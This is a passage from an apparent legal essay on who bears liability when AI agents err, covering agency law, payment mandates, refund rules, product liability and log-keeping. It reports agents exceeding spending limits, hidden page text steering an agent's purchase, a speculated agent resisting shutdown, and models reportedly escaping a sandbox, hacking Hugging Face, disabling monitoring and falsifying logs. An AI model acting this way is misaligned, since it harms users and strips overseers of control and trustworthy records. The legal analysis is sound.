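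Kolt uses agency law as a way to think about AI agents and expressly does not apply it to them directly. He finds the rule on negligent selection and supervision especially useful because it also covers decisions about design, deployment and oversight made before the harm occurs. To divide liability among developers, deployers and users, he would look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. He is less sure about the requirement that the harm be foreseeable, since AI agents do surprising things. A company that lets software spend other people's money can surely foresee that the software will sometimes spend too much, even if nobody can predict the particular mistake. If courts required someone to have predicted that particular mistake, almost no deployer would ever be liable.

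Others rely on the ordinary liability of users and firms. Arbel and colleagues count Maarten Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) among the work that holds the humans behind agents liable for the harms agents cause, an approach they consider necessary but insufficient. Ordinary liability can handle a simple case like *Moffatt*, in which a customer sued a company over a misleading statement and the tribunal applied the same rule it would have applied to a misprinted brochure.

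These approaches will often lead to the same defendant, but they require different evidence. To compare an instance's conduct with a human assistant's, a court needs the instance's instructions and a record of how it acted on them. If the question is whether the deployer selected and supervised `tripbot-3` carefully, the court needs test results and earlier complaints, and the 40-second transcript may serve as little more than an example. A traveller who has the transcript but can't get the company's test results would do better to rely on the comparison with a human assistant. One whose transcript is no longer available may have to rely on other customers' complaints.

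### Where the analogy strains

Agency law assumes that the agent has something to lose. When a human agent exceeds their authority, the principal can sue them for the loss caused by that breach of duty, and a court may also let the disappointed seller recover from them. `9d07` has no money and no longer exists, so somebody else has to bear whatever share of the loss would have fallen on a human runner. This may change less in practice than in theory, because a runner rarely has 2,300 euros to spare.

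The prospect of dismissal, fines or disgrace also keeps human agents in line. An AI agent doesn't necessarily care about any of these, and Kolt discusses why making it care might be unwise. He quotes Matthew Oliver, who points out that a program with its own finances to protect would have the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. A program that valued its freedom might resist shutdown. Kolt also argues that the usual problem with AI agents is competence. The threat of a penalty would not have helped `81c4`, which simply left out a number.

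Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong, so there has to be a wrong, and an AI instance treated as a tool owes no duties and can't commit one. If a court applied the rule literally, a company that replaced an employee with an AI instance would no longer be vicariously liable for the work. The court can avoid this by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a wrong, or by considering whether the company itself was careless.

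The Restatement's test for who counts as an employee is also a problem because it depends on the right to control how the work is done. Oliver warns that operators of AI programs could then avoid liability by failing to control them. This is a strong reason not to copy the test, at least for software. A deployer that lets an instance act without control increases the risk to everyone else and should not face less liability as a result.

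A human agent must also act with the care that is normal for similar agents, and special skills raise the standard. The same rule would hold a dedicated flight-booking agent to a higher standard than a general assistant doing the same job. Kolt worries that the largest developers would then avoid specialised products and leave them to companies with less money to spend on safety.

According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), loyalty and the position of third parties are the parts of agency law that software developers have thought about least. A human agent may not take a benefit from the other side of a deal without the principal's consent. Suppose `tripbot-3` prefers this booking agency because the agency pays its deployer a commission. The software receives nothing, so a rule about the agent's own benefits doesn't apply to it. The deployer receives the money but may not be the traveller's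 agent. Kolt would have AI agents disclose such conflicts. The traveller would want to know about this one because it could explain why the sub-agent saw only one seat.

### When the operator is enough, and when it is not

An employer can be liable even if nobody knows which employee was at fault. In the English case *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), a patient went into hospital to have two stiff fingers treated and was left with four stiff fingers. He couldn't say whether the surgeon, another doctor or a nurse had been careless. The Court of Appeal held the hospital liable because it was responsible for all of them and had not explained how the injury could have happened without negligence.

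The same reasoning suits a company that runs many instances. If one deployer ran both `81c4` and `9d07`, the traveller's claim against it should not depend on whether the parent dropped the limit or the sub-agent ignored it. In both cases, the deployer's system received the limit and placed an order for 2,300 euros. The traveller needs to prove those two facts, who operated the system, and any fault or defect the claim requires. Hugging Face would be in a similar position with OpenAI, whichever of the 700 instances had copied a given file.

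Identifying the instance can change the result when instances have different authority. Arbel and colleagues observe that a corporation's human agents must be individually identifiable, because otherwise nobody can tell whether someone with authority caused the corporation to act. The court in *CSX* made much the same point with its example of a night watchman.

A manufacturer might have a purchasing agent that may spend up to 10,000 euros and a customer-service agent that may buy nothing, both writing from the same domain. Suppose a supplier receives an order for 8,000 euros. The manufacturer has to pay if an instance of the purchasing agent sent it. If a customer-service instance sent it, the supplier can succeed only by arguing that the instance appeared to have authority, and a shared domain is weak evidence of that. Under the Model Law, the order would be attributable to the manufacturer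 in either case, so the dispute would move to article 8 and what each side could have expected. If the order had included an instance ID linked to a statement of what that instance may buy, the supplier could have checked its authority before shipping anything.

When several companies are involved, the reasoning in *Cassidy* no longer covers all of them, because a company doesn't normally answer for another company's staff or software. The traveller then has to show which company's instance went wrong. Comparing the order that reached the agency with the one that reached the airline may be enough to show that the mistake came from the agency's side. The traveller doesn't have to show which of the agency's instances was responsible, as that is for the agency to work out. The instance matters to the traveller only as a link to its operator, which Arbel and colleagues would call thin identity.

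The companies may need to know more once one of them has paid. If the agency refunds the ticket and wants its money back from the airline, it has to produce the message that misled its agent and show that the airline's agent sent it. Similarly, if Air Canada had bought its chatbot in *Moffatt* from a supplier, the customer's screenshot would still have been enough against the airline. But to recover the $650.88 from the supplier, the airline would probably have had to show whether the error came from the supplier's software or from its own instructions. It would have needed a record of the conversation and of how the chatbot was set up that day.

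## Who bears the loss when an AI agent makes a purchase

A traveller who paid for the 2,300-euro ticket by card can also complain to their bank, which must decide within weeks whether to return the money. Rules on who bears a loss already apply to signed payment instructions, although lawmakers wrote them with lost and borrowed cards in mind.

### Google's signed mandates

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The original version used three signed records, called mandates, for the user's intent, the cart and the payment. The newer version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a *checkout mandate* for what the agent may buy and a *payment mandate* for how it may pay. Each can be *open*, which sets conditions in advance, or *closed*,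 which approves one finished purchase. The old intent mandate roughly corresponds to the open stage, and the old cart mandate to the closed checkout mandate.

If the traveller is present, they see the finished purchase and sign both closed mandates. If they have gone to bed, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent drafts open mandates with the acceptable merchants, the acceptable items and a budget.
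2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model, shows the drafts to the traveller before they go to bed. The traveller confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, and the surface signs with the traveller's key. The mandates include the agent's public key.
3. The agent assembles an order, and the merchant signs a checkout with the price and terms.
4. The agent signs closed checkout and payment mandates with its own key. A hash ties both to the merchant's checkout.
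5. The credential provider, which supplies the card details, compares the payment with the open payment mandate and issues a payment token.
6. The merchant compares the order with the open checkout mandate, and its processor takes the payment. Both return signed receipts.

| Record | Who signs it | What it can prove in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The user, or the agent's provider | The conditions set in advance |
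| Merchant's checkout | The merchant | What it offered, and at what price |
| Closed mandates | The user if present, otherwise the agent | That the signer approved this purchase |
| Receipts | The merchant and the payment processor | Whether each accepted or rejected the mandate |

The second column has a weakness, because AP2 allows a trusted provider to sign the mandates in the user's place. The sample open mandate in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* carries a key labelled `agent-provider-key-1`. If the deployer signed the mandate, it is not independent evidence of the traveller's limit.

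The budget belongs in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies. The merchant receives the checkout mandate instead, so it doesn't see the budget. This makes commercial sense, since a seller who knew the budget might charge all of it. But it means the booking agency can still argue that the AI agent had apparent authority to make the purchase.

AP2 does not yet cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. If the traveller's mandate contained the key of `81c4`, then `9d07` could buy the ticket only by using its parent's key. The specification also leaves open how long companies must keep the mandates and how to decide disputes.

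### What Visa and Mastercard check

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses an earlier problem, that a shop can't easily tell a customer's agent from a hostile bot. An approved agent signs its web requests, and Visa has merchants check the signature with the agent's public key. According to VentureBeat, the agent sends what it intends to do, whether the shop already knows the customer, and optional payment details. The sample request in Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* is for browsing a catalogue and expires after an hour. Its signature covers the site and the page address, and the request has no field for a spending limit or an instance ID.

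Mastercard's Agent Pay puts limits in the payment token. According to a guide from the company Eco, the cardholder's bank requests a token with a maximum spend per session, a list of allowed merchants and an expiry time. Mastercard's network checks those limits before it approves a payment, so a token with a 400-euro limit should fail at a 2,300-euro checkout even if the merchant checks nothing.

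In March 2026 Mastercard added a record called Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) says the record links the cardholder, their instructions and the resulting purchase. Fourez is Mastercard's chief digital officer, and his promise that disputes will end "quickly and fairly" is a sales claim until it can be checked against actual disputes.

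| | AP2 | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what it identifies | The holder of an agent key, and whoever signed the mandate | An approved agent and, optionally, a known customer | A cardholder and an enrolled agent |
| What the merchant checks | The order against the open checkout mandate | The signature against Visa's registry | Possibly nothing; with Verifiable Intent, the user's authorisation |
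| Who would enforce a 400-euro limit | The credential provider, and the card network if it receives the mandate | Nobody, on the basis of the sample request | The card network |

None of the three needs to know which instance is shopping, although an AP2 provider could give each instance its own key.

The designs may converge. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on agent payments. Adoption is harder to judge. PPC Land reports that a scan in May 2026 found files for Google's related shopping protocol on only 26 of more than three million websites. Stripe says more than a million businesses accept its Link wallet, which Meta's agent Muse uses. The user must approve each total in Muse, and where a shop doesn't accept Link, the wallet issues a single-use card limited to that purchase. At present,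 an approval button and a restricted card probably protect more shoppers than signed mandates do.

### Refund rules written for people

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A transfer is *unauthorized* if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. After that, the cap rises to $500. If the consumer leaves a statement unchallenged for 60 days, there is no cap on losses from later transfers.

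The rule makes an exception when the consumer has given someone else the *access device* (a card, a code or another means of reaching the account). That person's transfers count as authorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this to a relative or co-worker who spends more than the consumer allowed.

The exception does not clearly cover an AI agent, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. A bank could argue that the traveller lent the card to the deployer or made the payment personally using software, and either argument, if accepted, would leave the traveller bearing the loss.

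A separate rule for credit cards caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, and it counts a use as unauthorized only if the user lacked actual, implied and apparent authority. Lending the card has much the same effect as under Regulation E. Credit cards have the advantage that the holder can sometimes raise a complaint about the seller against the bank, although the law limits this by price and distance and covers only the amount not yet paid off.

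*Chargebacks* come from the card networks' contracts. The customer complains to their bank, which sends the dispute through the network under a category such as fraud, non-delivery or goods that don't match their description. The merchant's bank takes the money back from the merchant, who can accept the loss or contest it with evidence. If the banks still disagree, the network decides. A signed mandate is strong evidence for a merchant accused of taking an unauthorized payment, so mandates may help merchants more often than customers.

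Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment made without the payer's consent is unauthorised, and the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The bank has to prove that the payer authorised a disputed payment, and a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough. The payer may have to bear up to 50 euros of the loss after a theft, or all of it if they were fraudulent or grossly negligent. Online payments also normally need strong authentication linked to a particular amount and payee, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that makes purchases while its user is asleep.

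EU customers have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, and card networks commonly allow about 120 days to dispute a charge. Either period can easily outlast the sub-agent's transcript.

### The agent exceeded a signed limit

Suppose the traveller signed an open payment mandate for 400 euros and the agent paid 2,300. The two payment mandates are enough to prove the breach, without determining whether `81c4` or `9d07` was careless. The credential provider should have rejected the payment, so there is also the question of why it went through.

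In the EU, the traveller has a strong claim to a refund because they consented to pay up to 400 euros and were charged 2,300. The bank would then try to recover the money from whichever company skipped the check.

American debit-card law is less favourable to the traveller. On the wording of the commentary, the traveller is treated as having lent the card to someone who overspent, and so bears the loss. The best counterargument is that the lending rule protects banks from private limits they couldn't have known about, and here the limit was in the payment data. But AP2 gives the mandate to the credential provider, which may be a separate wallet company, and the bank may never receive it. It is unsettled whether a limit in a mandate counts as notice to the bank. The argument is a little easier to make with a credit card, because an issuer that had seen the limit could hardly say that the agent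 appeared to have authority to exceed it.

The agent might also have bypassed the mandate and paid with a card saved in the browser. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The retailer has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the instruction not to buy stayed with the agent's provider. Each record is accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. In that situation the traveller would have trouble even in Europe, where the bank might point to a correct login and argue that giving software the password was careless.

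A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require some agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. Fortune notes that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved, which the shirt buyer lacks.

### The agent misread a vague instruction

Now suppose the traveller asked for "a cheap flight" without setting a limit, and the agent bought the only available seat because it judged the price low enough. Every signature is valid and the agency delivered the seat it described, so among the traveller, the bank and the agency, the traveller probably bears the loss. Ordinary chargeback categories don't cover a purchase made because the customer's own software misinterpreted the request.

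AP2 is meant to prevent this by requiring the agent to repeat back its understanding of what to buy. A merchant that finds the conditions too vague can also require the user to return and approve the final order. These checks help if people read the screen. If the traveller tapped "confirm" on a mandate with no price limit, they have signed the agent's misreading of their request.

Under European law, when a payment goes through the payee, as card payments generally do, the payer can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the authorisation didn't specify the exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. The rule suits cases where hotels and car-hire firms add charges later, but a traveller could argue that it also covers an agent's purchase, because the open mandate doesn't specify the exact amount. The bank would reply that the closed mandate did. The outcome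 would depend on whether an amount that the agent signed counts as one that the traveller authorised, which is unsettled.

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes an AI agent that books a family holiday within a $5,000 budget but buys non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. She argues that no rule decides whether the user, the model's provider, the merchant or another party bears the loss when a payment is authorised but wrong. She would set a rule in advance, for example that the loss falls on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The card industry did something similar when it made companies that hadn't adopted chip cards bear certain counterfeit losses. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney said at a November 2026 panel that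 AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. That rule would help less with the holiday booking, where it is hard to say what the instructions were.

### A web page misled the agent

Who should bear the loss depends partly on whose page misled the agent. If the airline's own page falsely said that only flexible fares were valid, the airline caused the mistake and should bear the loss. The signed checkout won't prove this, because it records the seat's price and terms but not the statement that led the agent to choose it. The traveller needs a copy of the page as the agent received it. Even then, a "not as described" chargeback fits badly, because the seat matched its description and the false statement was about the cheaper fares. A misrepresentation claim against the airline fits better.

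If the page belonged to a criminal, who bears the loss also depends on who made the payment. If the criminal tricks the agent into revealing a card number and then uses it, the payment is unauthorized and the bank should normally refund the traveller. (A single-use card limited to an approved purchase should make the stolen number nearly useless.) But if hidden text on the page persuades the agent to place the order itself, the records show the right agent, the right key and perhaps a price within the budget.

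Banks will compare this to a customer who falls for a scam and sends the money personally, which US law generally treats as authorized. The traveller will compare it to a stolen card, because they never saw the page and deceived nobody. The second comparison seems fairer to someone who set sensible limits, but the rules don't clearly adopt either. The EU's new Payment Services Regulation, provisionally agreed in November 2025, extends refunds to people deceived by criminals posing as their bank, but that protection would not cover a fake airline page.

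### How agents' terms assign the risk

OpenAI sells personal agents called Dots. Its *Service terms* (2026) make users "responsible for transactions made on your behalf" and require them to give appropriate purchase guidance, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas' *Apps Used At Own Risk*, a page from a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates the new duties for Dots users to 30 September 2026. The terms do not distinguish between an agent that exceeded a clear limit and one that misread a vague request.

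These terms can't remove a consumer's statutory rights against a bank, because US law doesn't let consumers sign away their protection for electronic transfers, but they do make it harder to pass the loss on to OpenAI. According to Wagman, the company's separate payment feature, ChatGPT Wallet, requires the user to approve every purchase and preserves the usual right to dispute card charges. Approval reduces unexpected charges, but a traveller who had tapped "approve" beneath a price of 2,300 euros would find it very hard to argue that the payment was unauthorized.

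Meta advertises Muse as the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections, which include lost or damaged goods, price drops and returns. PPC Land found published limits of £250 to £1,000 per claim, but these are in pounds and may not apply to Muse's American customers. A ticket for 2,300 euros would exceed all of these limits. None of the listed categories is specifically for an agent buying the wrong thing, though the returns cover might help with an item such as a shirt.

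Shops are also disclaiming liability for AI agents' mistakes. Instacart warns in its terms, quoted by ConductAtlas, that outside automated tools may "act inconsistently with your intent" and places that risk on the customer. Someone who sends a Dot to buy groceries there could therefore find that both the agent's provider and the shop have disclaimed responsibility for its mistake.

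## Claims against deployers and developers when evidence is incomplete

Suppose the bank refuses a refund and the traveller sues the company that deployed `tripbot-3`. The company deletes transcripts after 30 days, so those of `81c4` and `9d07` are gone. The traveller still has the original request, the confirmation e-mail and the card statement, but none of these shows which instance lost the 400-euro limit. The traveller therefore needs a claim that doesn't depend on identifying that instance.

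### Faults that belong to the company

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed that care. The traveller would argue that people at the company were careless before `9d07` started, so the claim doesn't require the software itself to have done anything legally wrong.

Under *strict product liability*, the claimant has to prove that the product had a defect, for instance in its design or warnings, and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Design claims are even easier in California, where, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the manufacturer has to prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks once the claimant has shown that the design caused an injury.

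| Alleged fault | In the flight case | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Limits pass between instances only as free text, though a payment token could carry them | Design documents, competing products |
| Warning | The deployer knew that sub-agents sometimes lose limits and didn't tell users | Earlier complaints, help pages |
| Testing | Nobody tried a booking with both a budget and a sub-agent | Test plans and results |
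| Safeguard | The agent could spend any sum without a second approval | The product's settings that day |

None of this evidence comes from the 40 seconds the sub-agent ran. The traveller still has to connect the fault to the loss, for example by showing that an approval screen would have stopped the purchase. Rerunning the same system could help show this even if the original transcript is gone.

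Claimants already plead cases against AI companies this way. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's June 2026 suit, which predates the Hugging Face attack, includes negligence and strict liability among its ten counts. American courts have not settled whether software is a "product" under product liability law, though in 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot.

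The traveller has a more basic problem, because courts developed these claims for injuries and damaged property and are reluctant to use them for a purely financial loss such as an overpriced ticket. They generally leave such losses to contract law, where the deployer's terms apply. Jake Moffatt could recover the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare because careless false statements are an established exception. Hugging Face would be better placed because the agents broke into its own computers, although a court might not count all of its clean-up costs.

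Claims against the developer of the underlying model are even harder, because the developer usually has no contract with the traveller and can blame the way the deployer set up the agent. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers.

### California bars one defence

Since 1 January 2026, a company sued in California cannot defend itself by arguing that its agent decided by itself to spend the money, even if it built the agent carefully. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would also bind the traveller, as a user of AI, if `9d07` had damaged somebody else's system.

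The ban probably changes few results. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had won with this argument and cited Air Canada's failed attempt to use it in a case about its chatbot. The bill's opponents, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would exclude any evidence about what an AI system had done, including evidence that helped show who else was at fault. The final text therefore lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or entity. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim.

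A deployer barred from pleading that the agent acted by itself could use much the same facts to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Here too, much depends on whether a court asks about the particular mistake or the general kind of harm. If it asks about the general kind, it is foreseeable that an agent trained to be persistent and told to hack could hack the wrong target.

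The companies can also use evidence of other people's fault to blame one another, or to blame a user who asked for "something cheap". They can't assign a share of the fault to the sub-agent, at least while the law doesn't recognise it as a person or entity.

### When nobody can say who did it

*Res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself") lets a court infer negligence from the accident alone. Traditionally, the accident must be of a kind that doesn't ordinarily happen without negligence, the defendant must have had exclusive control of whatever caused it, and the claimant must not have contributed to it. In an opinion by Justice Schauer, California's Supreme Court applied the doctrine in a case where something exploded above the face of a patient anaesthetised for the removal of a wart and her tonsils.

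The doctrine fits a single deployer with many instances quite well. If seventeen of its sub-agents had worked on a traveller's computer and one of them had wiped the disk, the deployer would control all seventeen, and failing to identify which one did it would not help its defence. The inference is weaker for the business-class ticket, because careful people also buy expensive tickets when only one seat is left. The traveller would need to point to the 400-euro instruction to show that something had gone wrong.

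The California Supreme Court's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) extended the doctrine to a group. Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed and woke with pain in his right arm and shoulder, which grew worse until he couldn't lift the arm. His medical experts thought the cause was an injury, probably from pressure. Several doctors and nurses had handled him while he was unconscious, and he couldn't say which of them was careless. The trial court dismissed the case. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that everyone who had control of his body, or of the things that might have injured him, could be called on to explain their conduct. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949), the judge at the second trial found against all the defendants, although those present at the operation had testified that they saw nothing that could have caused the injury.

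A traveller who was asleep during the purchase is in a position similar to Ybarra's, and Casebriefs' *Ybarra v. Spangard*, a summary for law students, even describes the doctrine as applying where medical staff "take the place of machinery". But Ybarra had entrusted himself to people who were all treating him in one hospital. The deployer, the booking agency and the airline are separate businesses, and at least one of them was on the other side of the sale. A court might reasonably demand an explanation from the deployer and the agency if both were working for the traveller, but demanding one from the airline would be a bigger step.

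In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), Charles Summers was hunting quail with Harold Tice and Ernest Simonson. According to Quimbee's *Summers v. Tice*, a bird flew up and both men carelessly fired towards Summers, who was walking ahead. One pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip, and nobody could tell who had fired them. The court, in an opinion by Carter (1948), upheld judgment against both hunters. Each could escape liability only by proving that his shot hadn't caused the injury.

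Under *Summers*, the claimant must first prove that every defendant was negligent, so the rule would not apply to the flight if only one of the three companies made a mistake. It would apply if the agency and the airline had both let their agents change fares without any check, one of the agents had upgraded the ticket, and neither company had kept the messages.

It could also have applied to the July attack if several AI companies had carelessly let their agents reach the same message board and nobody could tell whose agent had posted the Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face could then have asked a court to make each company prove that its agent hadn't posted them. But FindLaw's *Summers v. Tice Case Summary* adds that the claimant must show no third person could have caused the injury. Hugging Face couldn't have shown that if some of the agents had been Qwen instances on an unknown person's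 computer.

FindLaw also describes *Summers* as a forerunner of market-share liability, under which California's courts divided responsibility for a harmful drug among its makers according to their sales. A court could in theory divide a loss among AI companies according to how many agents each had on the board. But the drug was essentially the same whoever made it, while one company's agents may be much more dangerous than another's.

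### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the software's developer as a manufacturer, so a company that sells `tripbot-3` under its own name would normally count as its manufacturer. The developer of a model inside `tripbot-3` could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, and the claimant can demand full compensation from either.

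A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form, which is useful when the evidence is a transcript of a million tokens.

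The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes causation too. In technically complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

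Suppose someone asks a household agent to tidy a folder of family photographs. The agent starts several sub-agents, and one of them deletes ten years of pictures. The owner has no logs and doesn't know which one did it. Deleting the photographs looks like an obvious malfunction, so the owner should not need to identify the sub-agent to make a claim. But if a free backup exists, there may be no loss to compensate.

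The directive helps our traveller much less. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, but not purely financial loss. It also compensates only natural persons and excludes property and data used for professional purposes, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't use it.

Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Until a country does so, a claimant there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company, though national courts must still interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Products sold before the deadline stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software. This gap should close fairly quickly for AI agents, because a substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules.

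The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have dealt with fault-based claims, which can cover financial losses where national law allows it. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's proven fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because no agreement was in sight, and did so later that year. Negligence claims over AI therefore remain subject to each country's ordinary rules of proof.

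### Duties to make and keep records

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

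The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the three years a claimant has to sue under the new Product Liability Directive. A company could comply with it and have no logs left when the claim arrived. A flight-booking agent probably isn't high-risk, so the Act's logging rules wouldn't cover the traveller's purchase even in 2028.

A duty to report an incident can also create a record early, but California's law on frontier AI developers didn't require a report of the Hugging Face attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Even when an incident is reportable, the developer reports it within 15 days to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

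In the United States, a general duty to preserve evidence begins when a party should reasonably expect a lawsuit. Claimants often send a *preservation demand*, a letter listing what the company must not delete, so that it can't later say it had no warning. The traveller should send one as soon as the surprising charge appears, giving the time of the order and any identifiers on it.

Someone who was never the AI company's customer may need a court order to get chat records. The *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) asks a court to make OpenAI preserve and produce the complete chat logs and account activity of a user the applicant says is a threat, since she can't download those records herself.

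Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence in US federal courts. It applies when information that a party should have preserved is lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the deletion. The court must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence before it can tell the jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case outright. State courts have their own versions of the rule.

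The rule is of little use against routine deletion. If the deployer automatically deleted the transcripts on day 30 and the traveller first complained on day 35, the deployer probably had no duty to preserve them. If the traveller complained on day 20 and the automatic deletion went ahead, the deployer is exposed to sanctions, but it may avoid the harshest ones by showing that somebody forgot to switch the deletion off.

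### Getting machine records into a US court

Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers a log as evidence must show that it is genuine, but needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the party claims. A description of the system that made the log, with some evidence that the system produces accurate results, can meet this standard.

Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify this in writing, so an engineer usually doesn't have to testify in court. A similar certificate covers copied data, and a matching hash can show that the copy is complete.

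The hearsay rule probably won't exclude an AI instance's own log entries. It covers out-of-court statements that a party offers as proof of what they assert, and the federal definition requires a person to have made them. On the usual reading, a timestamp or a line written by `9d07` therefore isn't hearsay, but an employee's note in the same log may be. A jury could quite easily hear the sub-agent's explanation of why it bought the seat, even though that explanation is poor evidence of the cause.

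Parties will probably dispute logs mainly over tampering. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI's internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An opponent would use that allegation and the 96 transcripts containing falsified entries to challenge any log from the same systems. Because the threshold for admitting evidence is low, a judge would most likely admit the log and let the jury decide how much to trust it.

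AI analysis of logs is a different kind of evidence. If Hugging Face offered an AI analyst's conclusion that a particular agent had posted the credentials, the other side would want to know the analyst's error rate. In 2025, the federal judiciary proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to such machine output when no expert presents it.

### Whether fewer logs save money

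A company can't be forced to hand over transcripts it never kept, so the law may reward it for keeping few. Suppose a deployer receives 100 complaints a year over tickets that cost 2,300 euros each, and it was at fault in 60 of them. With full logs, the 60 customers win and the deployer pays 138,000 euros. Without logs, only 15 customers can prove their case, and it pays 34,500 euros. Deleting the logs saves it 103,500 euros, plus the cost of storage.

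Now suppose courts presume the deployer was at fault whenever it can't produce a log. It can no longer defend itself in the 40 cases where it did nothing wrong, so it loses all 100 and pays 230,000 euros. The presumption doesn't have to apply every time. If it applies in a share *q* of cases and the other customers win 15 per cent of the time, the deployer pays as much without logs as with them when

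q + 0.15(1 − q) = 0.6

which gives *q* ≈ 0.53. A court that applied the presumption in a little over half the cases would remove the saving, at least on these figures.

Existing rules only partly achieve this. Rule 37(e) doesn't apply to a log that the company never made or routinely deleted before anyone complained. The EU's disclosure rule has a similar weakness because it covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a company with no log hasn't withheld one.

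The presumption about mandatory safety requirements is more promising. The revised directive's recitals give the example of a product without legally required logging functions, which a court can presume defective. This gives logging duties some force in private lawsuits, but only where such duties exist. *Summers* has a similar effect among careless defendants, since only a company with good logs can prove that it didn't cause the harm.

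Deployers also need logs to fix their products, contest doubtful complaints and recover money from suppliers whose software was at fault. But European privacy law doesn't allow a company to store customers' conversations indefinitely in case somebody sues. A sensible rule would require companies to keep records of purchases and other consequential actions for a fixed minimum period, longer than card-dispute deadlines, and would presume a company at fault if it can't produce a record it should have.

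### The legal aftermath of the Hugging Face attack

On 3 August 2026, 13 days after OpenAI named its own models as the source of the attack, fifteen state attorneys general told its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material and warned of sanctions if it didn't. They also told it to protect whistleblowers and to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could run them safely.

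Most of the list concerns the company's conduct. The states asked for records of earlier break-ins, test procedures, internal complaints about safeguards, and notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself. They also asked for all materials on the unreleased model. If those materials include the model's weights, an investigator could rerun parts of the attack.

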